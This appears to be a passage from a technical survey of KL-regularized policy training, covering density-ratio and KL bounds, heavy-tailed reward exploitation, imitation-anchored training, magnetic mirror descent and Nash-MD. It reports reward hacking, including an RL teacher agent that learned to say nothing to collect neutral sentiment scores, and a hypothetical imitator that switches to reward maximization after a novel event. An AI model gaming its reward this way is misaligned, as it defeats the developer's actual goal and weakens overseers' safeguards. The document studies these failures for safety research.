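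Both designs' guarantees also weaken over repeated decisions, because the factors multiply. Ten choices by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence of ten actions ten billion times likelier. For ten separately rewarded responses from the fixed-anchor optimum, the limit on this increase is a factor of $e^{10R/\beta}$.

A limit on harm doesn't make a policy useful, either. Carey compared quantilizers with imitation and reinforcement learning on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, using rewards that an agent could exploit. The quantilizers did better on the true objective than the reinforcement learning agents, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one of the three environments, a control task, with $q = 0.01$.

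### Every policy along the way

After $t$ exact updates with a constant reward, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times $e^{a_t r}$, with the multiplier $a_t = (1-\lambda^t)/\beta$. The argument for the optimum needs no change except that $a_t$ replaces $1/\beta$:

$$\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \le e^{a_t R} = e^{(1-\lambda^t)R/\beta} \le e^{R/\beta}.$$

The multiplier approaches $1/\beta$ from below and never passes it, so every policy satisfies the bound, and early policies satisfy a tighter one.

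The policy after $t$ updates is the exact optimum of a fixed-anchor objective with a larger penalty weight, $\beta/(1-\lambda^t)$. In the worked example, that weight is 1 after one update, 0.15 after ten and 0.11 after twenty. Every intermediate policy therefore lies on the reward-KL frontier, so a developer who stops early gets the most reward available at that KL divergence from the reference model.

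The distance itself grows steadily. For a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{ar}$, differentiating the KL divergence with respect to $a$ gives

$$\frac{d}{da}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = a\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(r),$$

where the variance is that of the reward under the policy. This is never negative, so each update moves the policy away from the reference model or leaves it where it was, and no intermediate policy is farther away than the optimum.

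| Updates | Limit on the factor, both penalties | Actual factor for C | KL from the reference model (nats) | Limit on the factor, chained updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 60 | 35 | 0.51 | 259 |
| 10 | 674 | 163 | 1.66 | 67,000 |
| 20 | 6,500 | 423 | 3.26 | 4.5 billion |
| No end | 22,000 | 586 | 4.18 | none |

With chained updates, the limit after $t$ steps is $e^{t\eta R}$, which soon becomes too large to be useful. C can't become 4.5 billion times likelier, because its reference probability is 0.001, but a response that started at one in a billion could reach a probability of 1 within this limit.

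For exact updates, these results rule out a literal reading of He and colleagues' claim that the dual-KL objective allows exploration beyond the support of the reference model (the set of responses to which the model gives any probability). A response with zero reference probability stays at zero, and a rare one gains at most a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the reference penalty alone (the product $\alpha\beta$ in the paper's notation). Exact dual-KL training also cannot earn more reward than the frontier allows. The better trade-off between reward and KL that they measured against standard PPO more likely reflects how well each method optimized than any new region the policy could reach.

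### Changing rewards and other starting points

Rewards often change during training. A developer may retrain the reward model partway through, and in preference games a response's reward is its chance of beating an opponent that keeps changing. Let $r_i$ be the reward at update $i$. As with noisy reward estimates, the log-ratio after $t$ updates is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of past rewards divided by $\beta$, where $r_i$ has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{t-1-i}$.

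The weights add up to $1-\lambda^t$. If the rewards in each round span at most $R$, the log-ratios of any two responses differ by at most $(1-\lambda^t)R/\beta$. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so some response must have a ratio of 1 or less. No response can therefore have a ratio above $e^{(1-\lambda^t)R/\beta}$.

The proof makes no assumption about where the rewards come from, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses each round's rewards after seeing the current policy. But the frontier property no longer holds, at least in its original form, because each policy is now optimal for an average of past rewards, which may differ from the reward the developer cares about at the end.

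The limit depends only on the spread of rewards within a round, so using advantages instead of rewards doesn't change it. Rescaling the rewards does. For example, if a trainer divides rewards of 0 and 1 by a standard deviation of 0.1, their range becomes 10, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the limit rises from $e^{10}$ to $e^{100}$. The step size can vary freely because the weights still add up to at most 1. If a controller varies $\beta$, the limit computed from the smallest value used so far still holds.

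*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) introduces Nash-MD, in which the rewards change between updates. Each exact update keeps a share of the old log-ratio and takes the rest from the current win probabilities divided by $\beta$. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so $R$ is at most 1. If a policy starts at the reference model, its probabilities therefore stay within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference model's.

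The starting point matters more here than it did for the limit of training. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), the paper that introduced INPO, sets the first policy equal to the reference model, as the proof requires. Some developers may prefer to continue from an earlier checkpoint. Let $S$ be the gap between the largest and smallest log-ratios at that checkpoint. The log-ratio then contains an extra term that shrinks by $\lambda$ at each update, and the limit becomes

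$$\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \le \exp\!\Big(\frac{R}{\beta} + \lambda^t\Big(S - \frac{R}{\beta}\Big)\Big).$$

If $S$ is at most $R/\beta$, the original bound holds throughout. If $S$ is larger, the excess in the exponent decays as $\lambda^t$. In the worked example, twenty chained updates leave a checkpoint with $S = 22.2$. If training continues from that checkpoint with both penalties at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the bound starts at 4.5 billion, falls to about 1.6 million after ten updates, and comes within 10% of the original 22,000 after 47. A developer who releases a checkpoint early in such a run can't rely on the original bound.

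### Why a KL limit says less about rare events

The density-ratio bound also yields the earlier limit on KL divergence, $R/\beta$, because an average log-ratio cannot exceed the largest one. A second bound follows from the derivative above. A quantity confined to an interval of width $R$ has a variance of at most $R^2/4$. Integrating $aR^2/4$ from 0 to $1/\beta$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{R^2}{8\beta^2}.$$

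The second bound is tighter when $\beta$ exceeds $R/8$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, it gives 0.125 nats, while the simpler bound gives 1. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it gives 12.5 nats and the simpler bound gives 10. Both bounds hold for every intermediate policy, with $(1-\lambda^t)/\beta$ in place of $1/\beta$.

To see what a KL limit $K$ means for a harmful event, let $p$ be its probability under the reference model and $P$ its probability under the trained one. Grouping the responses into harmful and harmless cannot increase the KL divergence, so

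$$P\ln\frac{P}{p} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-p} \le K.$$

When $p$ is tiny, this limits $P$ to roughly $K/\ln(1/p)$, which falls very slowly as $p$ shrinks. The table compares the two kinds of limit at $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The density-ratio limit is given in a slightly sharper form, in which the factor of 22,000 multiplies the odds of the event.

| Rate under the reference model | Highest rate the density-ratio bound allows | Highest rate a KL limit of 10 nats allows |
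|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0022% | 52% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000022% | 39% |

Even a small KL limit can allow a rare event to become much more likely. At $\beta = 1$ the limit is 0.125 nats, which would allow the probability of a one-in-a-million event to rise to 1.5%. The density-ratio bound at the same $\beta$ keeps that probability below three in a million.

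Exact training satisfies both limits, so the stronger one applies. A developer who knows only that the measured KL divergence is below 10 nats can rely only on the limit in the right-hand column, because many policies at that distance concentrate all of their difference from the anchor on a few rare responses. Developers are usually in this position because updates are inexact in practice.

### When rewards have no useful upper limit

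Every result so far needs a finite $R$ of reasonable size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens without one. They call a reward heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They prove that, for any such reward, a policy can have an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference model as close to zero as you like.

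The construction adds a very small amount of probability to extreme rewards. Suppose that under the reference model the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. For $t$ of one million, the construction raises this chance from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ and scales down everything else to match. The average reward rises by at least 10, because one response in 100,000 now scores over a million, but this gain has no value if the extreme scores are errors. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, even though those responses have become ten trillion times likelier.

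For a heavy-tailed reward, $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$, so the fixed-anchor objective has no maximum. Adding the proximal term does not fix this, because the first update with both penalties also requires the average of $e^{ar}$ to be finite for some positive $a$, which it is not. Both penalties are KL divergences, and a policy can keep both small while its expected reward grows without bound.

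Quantilizers do better here because their factor of $1/q$ doesn't depend on the reward, but they may still be of little use. Kwa and colleagues analyze selecting responses whose measured reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. When the error in the measured reward is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold brings the average true quality back to that of the reference model.

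The simplest reply is to bound the reward, so that the density-ratio bound applies again. Kwa and colleagues accept that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophe, but point out that clipping can distort the goal. A trading agent, for example, would receive the same penalty for every loss past the clipping threshold. When scores only stand in for human approval, extreme values are more likely to be errors, so clipping does less harm.

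A model with a finite context window can produce only finitely many responses, so its rewards are technically always bounded. Kwa and colleagues note this, but add that a reward can still behave as if it were heavy-tailed when its largest values are large enough. The bound still holds in that case, but $R$ is too large for it to be a useful constraint.

The best reply is empirical evidence from Kwa and colleagues, who tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found distributions mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model would score too highly. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so the penalty would outweigh the gain. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences for one fairly small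 model, so the result may not hold for other reward models.

Light-tailed errors also do not guarantee that more optimization helps. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, true quality grows without limit as $\beta$ falls. But they think real errors violate independence. In their example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact for unusually good or bad responses but noisy for ordinary ones, with errors that average zero. The highest scores then come mostly from ordinary responses with large positive errors, and selecting for ever higher scores drives average quality back to zero. The density-ratio bound still limits harm in this case, but it does not ensure that a higher reward means better responses.

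### When the reference model is itself the problem

The bound is a multiple of the reference model's own rate of harm, so it is useful only if that rate is low. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference model that imitates people the developer trusts. A policy can be close to the imitator without being close to those people. If the people never take some action but the imitator takes it with a small probability, a policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator and infinite KL divergence from the people.

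Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and favors simple ones. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event, then act to maximize the reward. No past data can rule this out. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the weight of the same hypothesis without the switch. Training can then amplify that weight. A factor of 22,000 would raise one in a million to about 2%, and at $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is 485 million, which is too large to impose any limit here. More training data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

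Cohen and colleagues looked for a practical analogue with the language model Mixtral as the reference. Their agent played a teacher and earned reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. With a total KL limit of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and scored 0.5 each. Most of the KL divergence came at the start. After that, continued silence was likely under the reference model, so it added very little. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

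They argue that real teachers fall silent like this in fewer than one conversation in 22,000, so the agent was probably more than 10 nats from human behavior even when it was within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is a plausible guess about the training data, which they did not measure. They used a fixed budget because a constant penalty per token either failed to restrain the agent once it found a high-reward strategy or stopped it from learning. The density-ratio bound suggests why a constant penalty would struggle. The agent collects a reward for each reply, so $R$ grows with the number of replies, and the agent can fit in more replies by keeping them short.

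One reply is that a developer can test the reference model directly instead of trusting the people it imitates, so that the bound starts from the model's measured rate of harm. This works for situations the tests cover, but the theorem is about novel ones. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory describes an idealized learner and that their experiment confirmed only part of the argument. In the experiment, silence was simple and earned a high reward, but its simplicity didn't come from its being optimal, whereas in the theorem it does.

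Their remedy is a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help instead of acting. If the true description of the trusted people is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they would. A limit on KL divergence from the imitator then also limits KL divergence from the people, and the same holds for density ratios. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, but it would fit into a two-penalty scheme without changing the proofs above, because it changes only the reference distribution.

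## How does magnetic mirror descent combine the two penalties in games?

In magnetic mirror descent (MMD), both players of a game apply the two-penalty update at the same time, each against the other's current policy. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the policies converge to a regularized Nash equilibrium if the steps are small enough. At this equilibrium, neither player can increase its reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from its reference model by changing only its own policy. The proximal term only slowed training when the reward was fixed and the updates were exact, but in games training can fail to converge without it.

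### An opponent that adapts

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time.

If the players use only the fixed penalty, with $\beta = 0.1$ and even play as the reference, each update moves a player all the way to the best penalized response to the opponent's last policy. If the first player starts at 60% heads, the second replies with 1.8% heads. The first then switches to almost always tails, the second to almost always heads, and the first to almost always heads. The players keep cycling this way and never settle at the equilibrium, even though both references are exactly there.

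Near the equilibrium, chained updates with no fixed penalty spiral outward, and a smaller step slows the spiral but cannot stop it. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' log-odds of heads, which are both zero at the equilibrium. Each update changes them to about $x + \eta y$ and $y - \eta x$, so $x^2 + y^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2$. The payoffs move the pair of policies sideways around the equilibrium, never toward it. With $\eta = 0.1$, the squared distance doubles about every 70 updates.

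Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, cite proofs that the learning dynamics behind policy-gradient methods cycle in games with several moves as well as in one-move games.

### The update and its magnet

Let $q_t(a)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy. Each player's update has the same closed form as for a single policy, with $q_t$ in place of the reward:

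$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_t(a)^{\lambda}\,e^{\eta\lambda q_t(a)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the magnet, and Sokota and colleagues call its weight $\alpha$ instead of $\beta$. Each player has its own magnet and needs to know only the payoffs of its own actions.

When the policies stop changing, each has the form $\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{q^*(a)/\beta}$, so each is the fixed-anchor optimum against the other. If the magnet is uniform, economists call this a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but do not always choose the best one.

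In matching pennies with an even magnet, the fixed penalty divides both new log-odds by $1 + \beta\eta$. Near the equilibrium, one update therefore multiplies $x^2 + y^2$ by

$$\frac{1+\eta^2}{(1+\beta\eta)^2}.$$

The inward pull is proportional to $\beta\eta$ and the sideways overshoot to $\eta^2$, so the pull exceeds the overshoot when $\eta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.1$, the squared distance shrinks by 1% per update at $\eta = 0.1$ but grows by 2.7% at $\eta = 0.3$, and it starts to grow at about $\eta = 0.2$. The fixed penalty supplies the pull toward the equilibrium, and the proximal term keeps the steps small enough for that pull to exceed the overshoot.

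### The convergence theorem

Write $D(u, v)$ for the KL divergence of one pair of policies from another, added over the two players, and let $z_t$ be the current pair and $z^*$ the regularized equilibrium. Theorem 3.4 of Sokota and colleagues implies that if $\eta \le \beta/L^2$, then

$$D(z^*, z_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{1+\beta\eta}\,D(z^*, z_t).$$

In a one-move game, $L$ is the largest absolute payoff. The theorem assumes that the game is zero-sum or has a similar structure, that the players know the exact payoff of each action, and that every action has positive probability at the regularized equilibrium. The KL penalty ensures the last condition as long as the magnet gives every action positive probability.

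The theorem establishes last-iterate convergence, meaning that the current policy itself converges, not only an average over past policies. This matters for neural networks because averaging their policies requires storing old copies or training another network to imitate the average.

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, the largest step the theorem allows is 0.1, and each update then divides the error by 1.01. About 70 updates halve the error, and about 700 reduce it a thousandfold. The proximal center gets 99% of the total penalty weight, compared with 90% in the earlier single-policy example. At the largest allowed step, the number of updates needed to halve the error grows as $1/\beta^2$, so it is about 280 at $\beta = 0.05$.

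This kind of bound was loose for a single policy, but in matching pennies it is exact near the equilibrium, because the factor above becomes $1/(1+\beta^2)$ when $\eta = \beta$. No other step size gives faster convergence there.

The proof resembles the one for a single policy, with an extra term for the adapting opponent. Its main inequality is

$$(1+\beta\eta)\,D(z^*, z_{t+1}) \le D(z^*, z_t) + (\eta^2L^2 - \beta\eta)\,D(z_{t+1}, z^*).$$

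The $\eta^2L^2$ term appears because each player responds to the opponent's old policy, and $L$ bounds the resulting error. Both $\beta\eta$ terms come from the curvature of the fixed penalty. The payoffs contribute no pull of their own because the two players' gains and losses cancel. If $\eta \le \beta/L^2$, the bracket is zero or negative, so dropping the last term gives the theorem.

The proof therefore requires $\beta > 0$ for two reasons. Without the fixed penalty, no positive step size would satisfy the condition, and, as with a single policy, the error would not have to shrink. Chained updates do spiral outward in matching pennies, so the problem is not only in the proof. Sokota and colleagues likewise point out that if distance is measured by squared differences instead of KL divergence, setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary gradient play, which cycles or diverges at any positive step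 size.

The density-ratio bound also applies to every intermediate policy, because its proof allows the rewards to change after each update. In a one-move game with payoffs between −1 and 1, if each player's policy starts at its magnet, no action ever becomes more than $e^{2/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the magnet.

### Experiments on board and card games

Sokota and colleagues tested MMD on several kinds of games, and their theorem covers only some of the results.

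| Games | Version of MMD | Result | Does the theorem cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four one-move games from Diplomacy | Exact payoffs, constant $\beta$ | Exponential convergence to the regularized equilibrium | Yes |
| The same four games | Payoffs estimated from sampled actions | Convergence | No |
| Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, 2×2 Dark Hex | One update to each player's whole strategy | Exponential convergence to the regularized equilibrium | Yes |
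| The same four games | A separate update at each decision | Convergence, with occasional setbacks | No |
| The same four games | Falling $\beta$, or a moving magnet | Approach to an unregularized equilibrium | No |
| 3×3 Dark Hex, Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Neural network, falling $\beta$ | Harder to beat than two other methods | No |

In the board game Diplomacy, players move simultaneously, so a single turn can serve as a one-move game. Sokota and colleagues took four such turns from a two-player version, with 4 to 50 actions per player, and estimated the payoffs with an existing evaluation model. MMD with $\eta = \beta$ converged faster than two earlier algorithms when all three used the largest step sizes for which convergence had been proven.

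All three algorithms were faster still with larger steps. For MMD, this may be partly because the limit on step size was stricter than necessary. The payoffs lay between 0 and 1, which gives $L = 1$. Subtracting 0.5 from every payoff would leave the updates unchanged but reduce $L$ to 0.5, so the theorem would allow steps four times as large.

Kuhn and Leduc poker are very small versions of poker, and in Dark Hex the players cannot see each other's stones. For games with several moves, the theorem requires a representation that gives a probability to each whole sequence of a player's own actions. Reinforcement learning methods usually update the policy separately at each decision instead. Updating separately also converged in all four games at every $\beta$ tested, with steps of $\beta/10$. The error shrank at a roughly constant rate over long stretches, though it did not fall at every update.

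For the two largest games, Sokota and colleagues built MMD by modifying PPO. They measured exploitability, which is how much an opponent can win by learning to play against a fixed policy. To do this, they trained an opponent for 10 million steps. In Dark Hex, where every game has a winner, the opponent won every game against ordinary PPO, about 80% against an older method called neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), and 60% against MMD. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the opponent averaged 0.90 per game against PPO, 0.78 against NFSP and 0.15 against MMD.

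The gap is large, but the comparison was uneven because Sokota and colleagues tuned $\beta$ and $\eta$ for MMD and used default settings for the other methods. The opponent may also have missed better replies, so the true exploitability could be higher. The experiment supports using both penalties in neural networks, but $\beta$ fell during training, from about 0.16 after one million steps to 0.05 after ten million, so it does not test whether a fixed penalty of constant weight would do as well.

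### A magnet that imitates people

The magnets in those experiments were uniform, so they contained no information about how to play. An earlier paper, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), used a model of human play as the fixed target. Programs that learn only by playing themselves can beat people, but their moves often make little sense to the people who have to cooperate with or learn from them. Models that only imitate people are easier to understand but play worse than the people they imitate.

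In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues combined an imitation model with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by simulating possible continuations. The search favors moves with high probability under the imitation model, which works roughly like a KL penalty toward that model, although the imitation model comes first in the divergence. The chess models imitated online players rated around 1100, 1500 and 1900, and the Go model imitated professionals. The table gives the percentage of human moves that matched each program's first choice.

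| Players | Imitation only | Best search setting | Weakest penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

A moderate penalty improved both strength and accuracy. At some settings, the program with search predicted human moves better than the imitation model alone and won more than 90% of its games against it. Accuracy improved most in predicting the moves of the strongest chess players, probably because they plan further ahead and the imitation model does not capture that planning. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people, so their evidence on strength comes only from games against the imitation models.

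Moving the policy some distance from the imitator brought it closer to the people being imitated. This complicates the worry that a policy can be close to an imitator but far from those people. But the test measured agreement on ordinary moves, and Cohen and colleagues were concerned about actions that people almost never take.

Jacob and colleagues introduced the piKL-hedge algorithm for games with simultaneous moves, where this kind of tree search does not work. Each player maximizes its expected payoff minus a weight times its policy's KL divergence from the human model. This is the fixed-anchor objective with an opponent. In Diplomacy without negotiation, piKL-hedge predicted human moves as accurately as imitation learning and played much better.

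PiKL-hedge builds each policy from the payoffs of all past rounds, while magnetic mirror descent (MMD) takes a proximal step from the latest policy. Sokota and colleagues explain that the convergence proof for piKL-hedge allows noisy payoffs but applies only to the average of past policies, while their proof for MMD applies to the current policy but requires exact payoffs. A developer who wants to keep a trained network near a human model would prefer a proof that applies to the current policy, but would rarely have exact payoffs.

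### Magnets that move

Researchers who study games often want an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could win more by changing its policy. For them, the fixed penalty is a source of error. Suppose that in matching pennies the first player's magnet chooses heads 90% of the time, the second player's magnet chooses heads half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the regularized equilibrium, the first player chooses heads 50.5% of the time and the second 44.6%. The first player could gain about 0.11 per game by always choosing tails, but its penalty would increase by more than that.

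With a uniform magnet over $n$ actions, a player at the regularized equilibrium can gain at most $\beta\ln n$ by changing its policy. A smaller $\beta$ reduces this error, but the number of updates needed grows as $1/\beta^2$. One way to avoid this tradeoff is to keep $\beta$ fixed and move the magnet.

Sokota and colleagues tried a magnet that trails behind the policy. With $\rho_t$ as the magnet at update $t$, their rule was

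$$\rho_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \rho_t(a)^{0.95}\,\pi_{t+1}(a)^{0.05},$$

with $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The policies appeared to converge to a Nash equilibrium, in some cases much faster than when $\beta$ fell over time. Sokota and colleagues had no proof of this and left the question to future work.

A trailing magnet no longer keeps the policy near the original model. If the payoffs $q$ were constant, each update under these settings would eventually add $q/30$ to the log-ratio between the policy and the original magnet. Thirty such updates would add $q$, the limit under a fixed magnet with $\beta = 1$, and the total would keep growing. The density-ratio bound limits how far the policy can get from the current magnet, but not how far it can get from the original model that the developer tested.

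In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) move the magnet in rounds. Their method, iterative MMD, keeps the magnet fixed until the players reach the regularized equilibrium, then uses the resulting policies as the magnets for the next round. In effect, the magnet is a second proximal center that changes less often than the first. With a constant reward $r$, $k$ complete rounds would give a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$, as chained updates with a step size of $1/\beta$ would.

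Chained updates spiral outward in games, but these rounds do not, because by the end of a round each player is responding to the opponent's new policy rather than the old one. Near the equilibrium in matching pennies, a complete round divides $x^2 + y^2$ by $1 + 1/\beta^2$, which is 26 when $\beta$ is 0.2 and 2 when $\beta$ is 1.

Yu and colleagues prove that the policies get closer to a Nash equilibrium every round and converge to one. They assume that each round runs until it fully converges and that the game has a Nash equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. Many games have no such equilibrium, since good players never make certain moves. The theorem also gives no convergence rate.

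NashPG approximates the exact rounds with a fixed number of PPO updates on sampled games. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no convergence guarantee.

The experiments compared NashPG with magnetic mirror descent (MMD) and three other methods on seven games, using 25 rounds of 10,000 updates in all but the smallest. In the four games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, NashPG usually ended with lower exploitability than MMD with a fixed magnet, although the two were about equal in Kuhn poker. In direct play on the three larger games, NashPG clearly beat MMD only at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, by an average of 0.11 per game. Its leads at Liar's Dice and Battleship, 0.008 and 0.004, were within the variation between runs.

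Both methods did badly when $\beta$ was very small, because sampling noise overwhelmed the penalty's stabilizing effect. A very large $\beta$ hurt MMD by moving its equilibrium away from the Nash equilibrium, and hurt NashPG mainly by slowing its progress from round to round.

Yu and colleagues proved convergence for iterative MMD, which is MMD with a switched magnet. Holeček and Lisý write that, to their knowledge, there are no convergence results for MMD when the magnet switches or when its weight falls over time. Taken literally, the first half of that statement is wrong. But Yu and colleagues' proof does not cover a trailing magnet, a falling $\beta$ or rounds that end early, so no theorem yet applies to the versions that people run on large games.

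Holeček and Lisý contrast MMD with Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), which subtracts the penalty from the payoffs and periodically resets its reference. They credit R-NaD with provable convergence to a Nash equilibrium. Yu and colleagues note that this guarantee also assumes exact rounds and does not carry over to the neural-network version. The two methods' guarantees are therefore more similar than Holeček and Lisý suggest.

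Their own experiments compare R-NaD with MMD, which used a fixed uniform magnet. Neither used the learned simulation. They estimated exploitability, summed over both players, by training opponents against the final policies. In Goofspiel, a bidding game played here with 13 cards, the estimate was 0.36 for R-NaD and 0.73 for MMD. In a small version of Battleship, MMD had the lower estimate, 1.02 against 1.16, but the ranges across runs overlapped. The two algorithms differ in more than their reference policies, so the resets may not explain the gap in Goofspiel.

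## How does Nash-MD use a geometric mixture with the reference model?

Nash-MD trains a policy on comparisons between responses. Each update uses a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference model as the center of the KL penalty, which is equivalent to the two-penalty update. The same mixture is also the opponent that the new policy is trained to beat. This allows larger steps, but it changes the policy that training converges to unless the mixture's weight on the reference model falls to zero. The version used on language models keeps that weight constant.

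### Preferences that form a cycle

A reward model gives every response a single score, so it cannot represent preferences that go in a circle. A group can easily have such preferences even when each member's own ranking is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

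Munos and colleagues give an example of this kind and propose learning a preference model instead. The model estimates $P(y \succ y')$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. The goal of training is then to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

Rewards and win rates can disagree even when preferences don't form a cycle. The usual reward model, Bradley-Terry, sets the log-odds that one response beats another equal to the difference in their rewards. In another example from the same paper, rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69 for A, B and C reproduce every preference exactly, but the policy must give A twice as often as B. Giving A two-thirds of the time and B one-third earns an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving C. But always giving C wins 50.5% of comparisons against that policy. A strong KL penalty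 can act much like the constraint on A and B.

Win probabilities also keep the reward range $R$ at 1 or less, while the log-odds in a reward model can grow without limit as a preference becomes more certain.

### The regularized preference game

Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the average probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. Munos and colleagues add the fixed penalty for both players:

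$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

(Their symbol for the penalty weight is $\tau$.) The game treats the two players alike, and at the regularized Nash equilibrium both use the same policy $\pi^*$. That policy is the fixed-anchor optimum when the reward is the chance of beating $\pi^*$ itself:

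$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta}.$$

Only one policy satisfies this condition. Suppose $\pi$ and $\rho$ both do. Take the difference of their log-probabilities, multiply it by $\pi(y) - \rho(y)$ and sum over responses. The result is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \rho) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho \Vert \pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\big[P(\pi \succ \pi) - P(\pi \succ \rho) - P(\rho \succ \pi) + P(\rho \succ \rho)\big].$$

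Each policy has a win rate of 1/2 against itself, and the two middle terms add up to 1, so the bracket is zero and the policies are equal. The proof also works for cyclic preferences, but it requires $\beta > 0$.

In the cycle above, with win probabilities of 2/3, suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At $\beta = 0.05$, their equilibrium probabilities are about 0.449, 0.132 and 0.419. C gains most because it beats the common response A. B gains a little because it beats C.

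The equilibrium is also fairly close to the reference model. A policy wins half its games against itself, and the reference model's win rate cannot be negative, so the earlier bound on KL divergence gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 1/(2\beta)$.

### The mixture as center and as opponent

Let $m_t$ be the geometric mixture at update $t$:

$$m_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_t(y)^{\lambda}.$$

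Write $\gamma$ for $1/(\beta + 1/\eta)$, the inverse of the total penalty weight, so that $1-\lambda = \beta\gamma$. Munos and colleagues call $\gamma$ the learning rate. A Nash-MD update forms the mixture, finds each response's chance of beating a sample from it, and raises the mixture's probabilities accordingly:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \Big[P(\pi \succ m_t) - \frac{1}{\gamma}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, m_t)\Big], \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto m_t(y)\,e^{\gamma P(y \succ m_t)}.$$

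The magnetic mirror descent (MMD) update of the previous section already uses the mixture $m_t$ as its center. The fixed penalty and the proximal term always combine into one KL penalty measured from $m_t$, so the update maximizes $P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \frac{1}{\gamma}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert m_t)$. By Sokota and colleagues' result on step sizes, ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game with step $\gamma$ gives the same update. Nash-MD changes only the opponent, from $\pi_t$ to $m_t$.

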